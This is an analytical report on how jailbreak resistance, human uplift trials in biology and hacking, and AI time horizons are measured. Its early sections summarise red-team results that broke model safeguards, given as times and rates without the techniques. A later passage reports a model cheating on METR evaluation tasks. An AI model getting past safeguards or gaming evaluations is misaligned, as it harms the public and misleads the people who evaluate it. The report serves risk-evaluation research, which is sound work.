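One successful jailbreak proves that somebody can get past the safeguards, so it is easier to interpret than a failure to find one. But it doesn't show how useful the answers are. Anthropic's researchers tested two jailbreak methods on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2 percent correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3 percent with one method and 49 percent with the other. Some attackers may therefore get past the safeguards but receive much worse advice. The researchers were not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two methods suggests that other methods could reduce accuracy less.

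There is some evidence that such methods exist. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it reported that the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI's jailbreaks of that model appeared to preserve its performance on public hacking tests.

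Developers usually fix the weaknesses that testers report, so a break is also weak evidence about the system that people will eventually use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran outside red-teaming campaigns on the model's hacking safeguards, and it reported that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. This is good evidence that the known attacks no longer worked, but weaker evidence about others, because it does not show how long a tester would need to find a new one. After OpenAI blocked the attacks on GPT-5.6, AISI expected further testing to turn up similar methods, according to Penligent.

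### Time to first break

When testers break a system, the working time they needed is a natural measure of its strength. In the best-known example, AISI needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The two attacks worked about equally well, getting the first model to comply with 98 percent of the harmful requests and the second with 89 percent.

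In the full version of its trends report, UK AISI also found large differences among systems at a given time, and even within a single model. The comparisons include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
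| The same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | About 5 hours |

The seven-hour figure therefore applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects in one of the better-defended models, and is far from typical of AI models in general. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards, and found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

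The institute's 2026 results mostly concern hacking. With six hours of expert work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that succeeded on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. Penligent reports that AISI also found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI had meanwhile used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. On Claude Fable 5, AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours but had not reported a universal one after about two more days.

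The earlier trend from 10 minutes to seven hours concerned biology, so these figures do not continue it. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are not a sign that safeguards have become weaker. They might even be an improvement on the 10 minutes AISI once needed for requests outside biology, but the requests and models were too different to tell.

Each of these times also appears to come from one successful attack on one system, so luck plays a part. If the experts have a constant chance of success per hour, a single result of seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about two hours to about 275. Large ratios between times are more informative. If two systems were equally strong, there would be only about a 2 percent chance that the second took at least 40 times as long as the first, and about a 9 percent chance that it took at least ten times as long. The difference between the two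 companies' models is therefore less certain than the difference between the two models released six months apart.

The result of a test depends as much on the tester's skill as on the system's strength. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did. The experts also bring methods and software they developed before the timed test began. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts. An attacker without such a tool would have to build or obtain one first, and an attacker with a better tool might need less time.

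Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk, and says that the team is working on better ones (Davies, 2025). Davies also says that the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. So the people who took seven hours over the newer model probably had better methods than they'd had for the older one, which would mean that safeguards improved more than the 40-fold increase suggests. On the other hand, the 10 minutes spent on the older model involved almost no search, because the weakness was already public. Without that public weakness, the older model might have lasted longer.

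AISI could give a time for every system in its trends report because it had broken all of them. Most bounty participants, however, never succeed. The 30 hours for Anthropic's final system is the time one tester reported spending on one high-risk jailbreak. The testers spent about 1,736 hours in total, and no one else found anything as serious. If every hour had the same chance of success, the estimate would be one high-risk jailbreak per 1,736 hours, with a 95 percent range from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000.

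Averaging only the successful testers' times makes a system look easier to break than it is for most testers, and the error can be large when people stop early. Suppose a jailbreak takes 200 hours on average, again with a constant chance of success per hour, and every tester gives up after 50. About 22 percent would succeed, in an average of only 24 hours. That average could never exceed 50 hours, however strong the safeguards were, because no one tests for longer than that.

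Comparing the fastest discoveries has a similar flaw. The researchers point out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, at 30 hours. But that was the only discovery in the final system, while the first system's minimum was the fastest of 13. If discoveries took 30 hours on average, the fastest of 13 would typically take between two and three hours. The researchers acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on how much testing a system received.

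Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends before all the patients have died or recovered. They use survival analysis, which includes the time observed for patients who have not yet had the outcome as well as for those who have. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies this idea to automated attacks. For each harmful request, it tries a fixed number of strategies in sequence and records which one first succeeds, or that none did. It plots the share of requests with a successful jailbreak against the number of strategies tried. The area under this curve is larger when jailbreaks come early, so it can distinguish a model that fails after a few strategies from one that fails only after many, even if both fail equally often in the end.

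A developer could draw the same curve for human testers, with hours in place of strategies, if it knew how many hours each tester spent. Anthropic could probably do this for the final system, because its logs record when each tester sent queries. The paper gives only the 1,736 hours for the whole group and the 30 hours for the tester who succeeded.

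## How long did participants get in biology and cyber trials, and what did they achieve?

The best-known uplift trials have allowed participants anything from five hours to eight weeks.

In the early biology trials, participants gave written answers. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and OpenAI published *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*. Anthropic ran its own planning trials in 2025, one of which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Hong and colleagues had participants work in a real laboratory, as did a small team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for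 offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised cybersecurity trial that AISI commissioned from RAND.

| Trial | Participants | Time allowed, and used where known | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, biology planning, 2024 | 36 people in teams of three, from novices to experts | Seven weeks, at most 80 hours each | Internet only | No significant difference between plans |
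| OpenAI, biology questions, 2024 | 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students | Five hours | Internet only | Small gains, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, acquisition planning with Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Up to two days | Basic internet resources | Average score 63% with the model, 25% without |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work, 2025 | 153 novices | 39 four-hour sessions; average attendance 37 | Internet only | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the core tasks |
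| Los Alamos pilot, laboratory work, 2025 | 10 employees with no laboratory experience | Two attempts of about three days each; six people needed the second | Internet only | 4 of 5 succeeded with the model, 2 or 3 of 5 without |
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking, 2025–26 | 157 people, from novices to technical users | Eight hours on the harder challenges | No AI tools | Mostly insignificant uplift; almost nobody finished the harder challenges |

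### Written plans

RAND's teams had seven weeks to plan a fictional biological attack, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Each team wrote one plan, so as much as 2,880 hours of work produced only 12 plans. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models, with four teams assigned to each. The graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly lower on average than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The models still had their usual safeguards and refused some of the participants' requests, so the trial tested what the public could get from them at the time. An attacker with a jailbreak might have gotten more.

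OpenAI's 100 participants each worked alone for up to five hours, which came to at most 500 hours in total but produced 100 sets of answers to compare. OpenAI provided a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, which avoided many refusals. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that real attackers would not have to stop after five hours.

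RAND's trial gave participants long enough to develop a plan, but it had so few plans to compare that it could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI's trial had a larger sample but could not have detected benefits that take weeks to appear.

To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave its contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. On average, participants with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. An earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also suggested some benefit, but even that trial's highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

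After its biology tests of Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to need stricter protection, so it released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards. Two days was long enough for this decision because the trial found a large difference between the groups. If both groups had scored about the same, Anthropic could not have told whether the model was unhelpful or the participants had lacked the time to use it well. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

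Anthropic's later system cards include trials with experts. People with doctorates did about twice as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone on a written task about reconstructing a virus. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), experts who planned a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 without one. Even the best plans were not fully workable, but the experts' gains suggest that models also help people who are not beginners.

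In a UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, with a range from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 percent of the AI group would have. Zhang and colleagues found that novices also made large gains on other computer-based tasks.

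### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Novices gained much less when they had to do the experiments themselves. Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants a four-hour introduction to AI tools before assigning them to groups, so that nobody would be held back by not knowing the basics. The participants then came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, five days a week from late June to late August 2025. They attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, or about 148 hours. To get credit for a session, they had to attend at least 3 hours and 36 minutes of it.

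Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions. The other 25 left early or missed too many, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. The researchers banned homework and gave participants access to their assigned tools only during sessions. The attendance figures are therefore a good record of effort, although participants probably spent some laboratory time waiting for experiments to run.

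The whole group worked roughly 22,600 hours, and nine people completed the core sequence. More people succeeded at individual tasks. The success rates in the table below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The ratios and the days available come from the full paper.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio, with 95% range | Approximate days available |
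|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 53 |
| Keeping human cells alive | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 53 |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 44 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 39 |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 23 |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 53 |

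Growing cells is the only task with reasonably good evidence of a benefit. In the full sample, the difference between the AI and internet groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended regularly, 80 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. Comparing only regular attenders also weakens the randomization, because the people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

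Models also seem to have saved time on this task. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. This left the typical person in the AI group about 22 days for virus production, compared with about eight days in the internet group, if they got that far. The AI group's higher success rate in producing a virus may therefore come partly from its earlier start, even if the models didn't help with the virus itself.

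The time limit clearly affected the result, since participants could make as many attempts as they liked and most had not completed the core tasks when the study ended. The limit would have been even tighter under the original rules. On the second day, the researchers made it easier to move past the first task because few people were passing it, and they later let anyone still stuck after ten days go on to the next tasks. They introduced the RNA task only in session 23, so nobody had more than 17 sessions for it.

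Hong and colleagues explain how they chose the number of participants but not why they chose eight weeks. They had expected more people to finish, as had a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters, who predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or longer periods to give participants enough time. Active Site lists the "compressed timeframe" among the likely reasons for the low success rates.

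Some evidence suggests that the AI group would have benefited from more time. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. But the researchers point out that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually.

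The researchers' pooled estimate is that participants with AI access were 1.32 times as likely to succeed at the core sequence as those without it, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is above one, and more favourable to AI than the raw counts, because the statistical model takes account of the AI group's better results on other tasks.

More time might not have solved every problem. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose pieces of DNA and materials for assembling them. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the correct ones. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that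 AI would have helped them.

The available models can also change during a long trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the last session, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before that session, so the results mostly reflect older models. When the researchers published the results in February 2026, even the newest models in the trial were about six months old.

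### Three days at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos pilot, published in December 2025, was much smaller. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The time limit came mostly from the experiment, which took about three days because the bacteria had to grow overnight between stages.

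On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, as did one of the five with only the internet. The others could then try again, and one more person in each group succeeded. That makes four with the model and two in the internet group, but the paper reports three in the internet group. With either total, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur about 26 percent of the time with two successes in the internet group, and 50 percent of the time with three.

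The internet group had one success on the first attempt, so only a perfect score in the AI group would have reached statistical significance. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small to test for an effect. They also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. For example, an expert might help someone write a better prompt or give brief advice before the second attempt, help that a lone attacker would not have.

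The researchers concluded that the task was too easy, because people without AI could mostly complete it, and a trial can't detect much uplift if the comparison group already succeeds. One of their suggestions for later studies is to make tasks harder by limiting the time. A tight deadline could separate the groups more clearly if the model saves time. But the trial would then measure how much AI helps people in a hurry, which may differ from how much it helps someone who can keep trying.

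The pilot also shows that using a model can waste time. Some participants found o1's answers so detailed that reading them slowed their work. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of the voice and vision system often gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

The UK AI Security Institute has reported more encouraging results for AI assistance from its own laboratory studies, but it did not give success rates or hours. It found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship. Both results may be right, since the tasks and models may have differed. People who were already doing well may also have had more reason to keep asking questions.

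### Hacking trials

Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) describes an early trial with 62 employees who volunteered to attack a practice system. About half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical jobs but little hacking experience. They first worked without a language model and then with Llama 3 405B. The researchers found no significant uplift. Because everyone used the model in the second stage, practice could also explain any improvement, and tiredness could have hidden a benefit.

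Aguirre and colleagues randomly gave half of their 157 participants access to AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three chains of hacking tasks, each leading from a first step to a complete attack. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with more technical experience. Most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant.

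In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), participants had eight hours to work on the harder attack chains, and almost nobody completed them, with or without AI. When so few people succeed in either group, uplift is almost impossible to detect, as was also the case for the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. An eight-hour trial can show that the attacks were too hard to finish in about a working day, but not whether AI would have made a difference over a month.

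The partial results suggest that AI mainly helped novices get started. Their uplift was strongest on the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, how long people choose to spend depends partly on whether they have AI. A trial that paid everyone to stay for the full eight hours might miss this benefit, because the comparison group would have to continue too.

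Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant. Because the figures exclude everyone who failed to finish, they could also understate the speed-up. If AI enabled some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average.

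The models' safeguards also took up some of the participants' time. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40 percent of those (roughly 16 people, or a fifth of the AI group) needed at least three follow-up messages. The hacking trial therefore probably understates the models' underlying abilities, unlike Hong and colleagues' trial, which ran without safety classifiers.

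The limit on human participants mattered much less a few months later, when Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands and carry out long tasks on a computer. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operator put no meaningful hacking knowledge into the prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

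This test had no participants to compare, so it was not another uplift trial, but it does show how quickly a result based on human participants can become outdated. The people in the original trial used chatbots and had to do most of the work themselves, so a longer session with the same tools would not have shown what an agent could do for them. The challenges had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding to future tests.

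Hacking contests provide larger samples, but their time limits are hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges. The analysis covered 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate, but the organisers did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the AI teams may already have been more skilled or more committed. The contest was open for 72 hours, and the results include teams regardless of how much of that time they spent working.

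### Human solve time as a measure of difficulty

Cybersecurity reports also use hours to describe how difficult a task is. If a human specialist needs three hours to break into a practice system, evaluators call it a three-hour task, however long a model takes to complete it. This figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent testing the model or trying to get the best performance out of it.

Evaluators can use many such tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes with a given probability. METR, a research non-profit, popularised the method. Its researchers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

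probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model that completes 64-minute tasks half the time will complete 16-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. The same model therefore has a horizon of 64 minutes or 16 minutes, depending on the success rate that the evaluator chooses.

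AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* mostly uses the stricter standard of an 80 percent success rate. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks. AISI's earlier trends report put the best models of mid-2025 at over an hour, but at a 50 percent success rate, so the two figures do not conflict.

In February 2026 the institute estimated that the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025 would have grown to about 45 minutes by the following spring. Instead, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert at least eight hours and the longest would take 12, so the institute could no longer use these tests to find where the model would start to fail.

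The human times are imprecise. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timed attempts for the six longest tasks, and another expert might have been much faster or slower. If all the times were double their true values, every model's horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the longest tasks had inflated times, progress would look faster than it was.

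Even estimates for a single exercise can change. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In July 2026, AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, but an earlier estimate for what appears to be the same exercise was 14 hours. The revision alone would make a model that completed the exercise appear capable of a task six hours longer.

Other researchers have found similar growth with different tasks. The firm Lyptus Research ran a study with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about three hours. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, which cover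 more than hacking.

Evaluators also limit the models in these studies, usually by number of tokens. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates horizons, so that it can compare models fairly. Without this limit, recent models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. On its longer simulated attacks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably still improve with more. A token limit affects a model's score much as a time limit affects a human participant's, but readers cannot tell from the human hours in the result how generous the token limit was.

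AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the institute's newest test, in which both OpenAI models solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their hacking safeguards disabled. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours without human help. That is the model's running time, so it does not mean that Zero Energy is a five-hour task or that it is easier than the 20-hour exercise.

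How evaluators score an attempt can affect the result even more than the human times do. METR measured the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks where the model sometimes cheated. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes the affected data, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and the method for timing human experts were the same. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

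## Do short sessions understate the help a determined actor could get?

Uplift trials last hours or weeks, but a determined attacker might work for months or years. A short trial may understate the help such a person could get from a model, depending partly on how the researchers measure help.

### Three measures of help

The first measure is the success rate of people who have the model. The second is the difference between their success rate and the comparison group's, which shows how many more people succeed because of the model. The third is the ratio between the two rates, as in "twice as likely to succeed".

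Time affects the three measures differently. Suppose that in each hour of work, a person with a model has a constant 3 percent chance of completing a task and a person without one has a constant 1 percent chance. The probability of success within T hours is then 1 − 0.97^T with the model and 1 − 0.99^T without it.

| Hours worked | With AI | Without AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
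| 5 | 14% | 5% | 9 points | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 78% | 39% | 39 points | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% | 5 points | 1.05 | about 480 |

A five-hour trial greatly understates how often people with the model would succeed if they kept going. It also understates how much the model would raise the success rate of an attacker who works for 50 hours. That increase peaks at about 54 hours and then shrinks as people without AI catch up, so the trial overstates it for an attacker who works for more than about 240 hours. The ratio of the success rate with the model to the rate without AI starts at 3 and falls toward 1, so a short trial always overstates the ratio for a longer effort.

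A ratio close to 1 is not necessarily reassuring. In this example, the model makes little difference at 300 hours because almost anyone patient enough to spend that long can do the task without it.

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this example, the odds ratio rises with time while the ordinary ratio falls, so a reader who confuses the two could wrongly predict the result of a longer trial.

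Speed is a more stable measure here. Half of the people with the model succeed within about 23 hours, and half of those without it within about 69. Researchers who record when each person succeeds can estimate this threefold speed-up whenever the trial stops, as long as enough people have succeeded by then. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the two groups had nearly equal final success rates at measuring tiny volumes of liquid, but the AI group's median time was about a third shorter (one-sided p = 0.016).

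### When the hourly chances change

In real tasks, the chance of success is rarely the same every hour. The next table changes one assumption of the example at a time. Each cell gives the success rate with AI, then without it.

| Change to the example | 5 hours | 50 hours | 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14%, 5% | 78%, 39% | nearly 100%, 95% |
| AI users spend their first 4 hours learning the tools | 3%, 5% | 75%, 39% | nearly 100%, 95% |
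| One stage takes everyone 24 hours | 0%, 0% | 55%, 23% | nearly 100%, 94% |
| Everyone must also master a manual skill, with a 1% chance per hour | both under 1% | 20%, 9% | 93%, 80% |
| Half of the people without AI can never succeed | 14%, 2% | 78%, 20% | nearly 100%, 48% |

With a learning period, a five-hour trial would suggest that the model makes people worse at the task. By 50 hours the early delay hardly matters. The short trial now understates even the ratio, which it overstated in the original example. Researchers can reduce the problem by training participants first, as Hong and colleagues did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to specify whether their results apply to people new to AI or used to it, and lists short, artificial tasks among the reasons a result may not hold elsewhere.

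If a task includes a stage that no advice can speed up, such as waiting for cells to grow, nobody finishes within five hours, so a trial of that length provides no information about the model. If the obstacle is a manual skill that people can only learn by practising, the difference between people with and without AI is only 11 points even in a 50-hour trial, compared with 39 in the original example. But the difference also lasts longer, because people without AI need much more time to catch up.

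The last row matters most for a determined attacker. In the original example, the comparison group catches up because everybody succeeds eventually. If half of them never succeeded, the difference at 300 hours would be 52 percentage points instead of 5. A five-hour trial can't reliably distinguish these two cases, because the success rate without AI would be 5 percent in one and 2 percent in the other.

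### Scores every 30 minutes

A trial that records only final answers can't show which of these patterns is closest to the truth. Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had participants submit their best answer so far every 30 minutes, along with their confidence in it.

The study, published in February 2026, had two groups of participants. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between having models and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer coding and design tasks, typically one task each, in one condition.

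Participants had up to 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions, four to six hours for harder written ones, five hours for coding tasks and 13 hours for a virology design task. Overall, novices with models were 17 percent accurate and those without were 5 percent accurate, a ratio of about 3.4. The study's summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the odds ratio (with a range from 2.63 to 6.87).

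On most of the tests, people with models scored higher the longer they worked, while scores without models stayed largely flat. If the researchers had stopped these tests earlier, they would have found less uplift on all three measures. This looks more like the case where some people can't succeed without AI. It doesn't fit the original example, in which the comparison group also makes progress and the ratio falls.

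However, the flat scores cover only a few hours, and the 90-minute questions had at most three checkpoints. Someone who can't answer a virology question in an afternoon could take a course and answer it a year later. Participants could also stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, while a determined attacker would be unlikely to give up after half an hour.

The exception was the 13-hour virology task, the longest in the study. People with only the internet averaged 0.582 and people with models averaged 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scores of people with models also fell slightly over time. The researchers suspect this happened because they gave every participant the key scientific paper and two hours to read it. If a model mainly helps people find the right source, giving everyone that source removes most of the benefit.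 The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and only about 15 people did the task, so the result is weak evidence in either direction. Still, it suggests that longer sessions increase uplift only if the model can help with the remaining work.

The participants were limited by more than time, since models often did better without them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 0.605 alone, while novices using models scored 0.422 with up to 90 minutes per question. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About 83 percent of participants with models reported checking the answers, but a beginner who checks an expert answer may well replace it with a worse one. An attacker who copied the best model's answers could have outscored these participants within minutes.

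More practice might help people use the models better, but it can take a long time. The ten people who answered the written questions had two months to get used to the tools, and some participants had already tested language models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. The novices may have added something to the model's work. But this comparison is less reliable than the others, because a few participants found the exam's questions posted online and the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

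### People and AI agents on the same clock

The time limit can also determine whether people or AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own, score higher in a comparison. METR tested both on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks it released in 2024. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

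METR (2026) suggests that this pattern arises because an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so more time or a second attempt adds little after it has found the easy ones. People are slower at first but can keep finding new kinds of improvement.

Agents from 2024 are now a poor guide to what current agents can do with more time. In July 2026, METR compared people and agents by cost on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, on each 1 percent improvement. It then calculated the budget at which people become better value than an agent. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, that budget was zero, because their apparent improvements were noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the highest estimate of that budget was around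 $3,000, enough for about 20 hours of human work.

People still overtook the agents on larger budgets, on a problem on which human contributors had already made dozens of improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out the newest models at the time, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expects agents to eventually be better value than people at any budget.

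METR has also had trouble finding tasks long enough to measure recent models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses tasks from RE-Bench and other sets, METR warns that its estimates become unreliable above 16 hours of human work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented results from a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The human advantage may therefore depend more on whether the work requires judgement than on how many hours people have.

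Short tests can also hide the difference between an old model and a new one. In another note from July, METR (2026) argues that new models probably improve most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. A developer that gives both models a small budget might conclude that the new one is only slightly more capable. A short uplift trial could also understate the improvement if the new model's main advantage is sustaining progress on a long project.

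### Experts in a hurry

Time limits can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if they apply to the experts it is compared with. In Zhang et al.'s study, novices had up to 90 minutes for the kinds of questions that experts had to answer in 15 to 30 minutes. The experts could use anything except language models and colleagues.

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. To match them, the experts would have needed about a quarter more correct answers on virology troubleshooting and about a third more on a test about human pathogens, where the novices scored 0.413 and the experts 0.310. Nobody knows whether another hour would have been enough. An expert who can look things up might gain a good deal from the extra time. But novices without models had up to 90 minutes on virology troubleshooting and scored only 0.051, less than a quarter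 of the experts' score, so time alone did not make up for their lack of knowledge.

The experts scored higher than the novices on the molecular biology test, 0.325 to 0.253, even though they had less time. More time would presumably have increased their lead. The study is good evidence that novices with models can match experts who have to answer quickly, but it doesn't show that they can match an expert who spends a week on a problem.

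METR's human baselines have a similar weakness. METR asks skilled contractors to finish each task as quickly as possible, but they know much less about the task's background than someone who does that work every day. METR therefore thinks the baseline times are probably too long, which would make the models look more capable than they are.

Averaging only the successful human attempts, as METR usually does, has the opposite effect, because it makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent but hardly changes the estimated pace of progress.

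### How long real programmes took

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, worked on biological weapons from about 1990 until police raided it in 1995. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its chemical weapons programme started in 1993 and led to deadly attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

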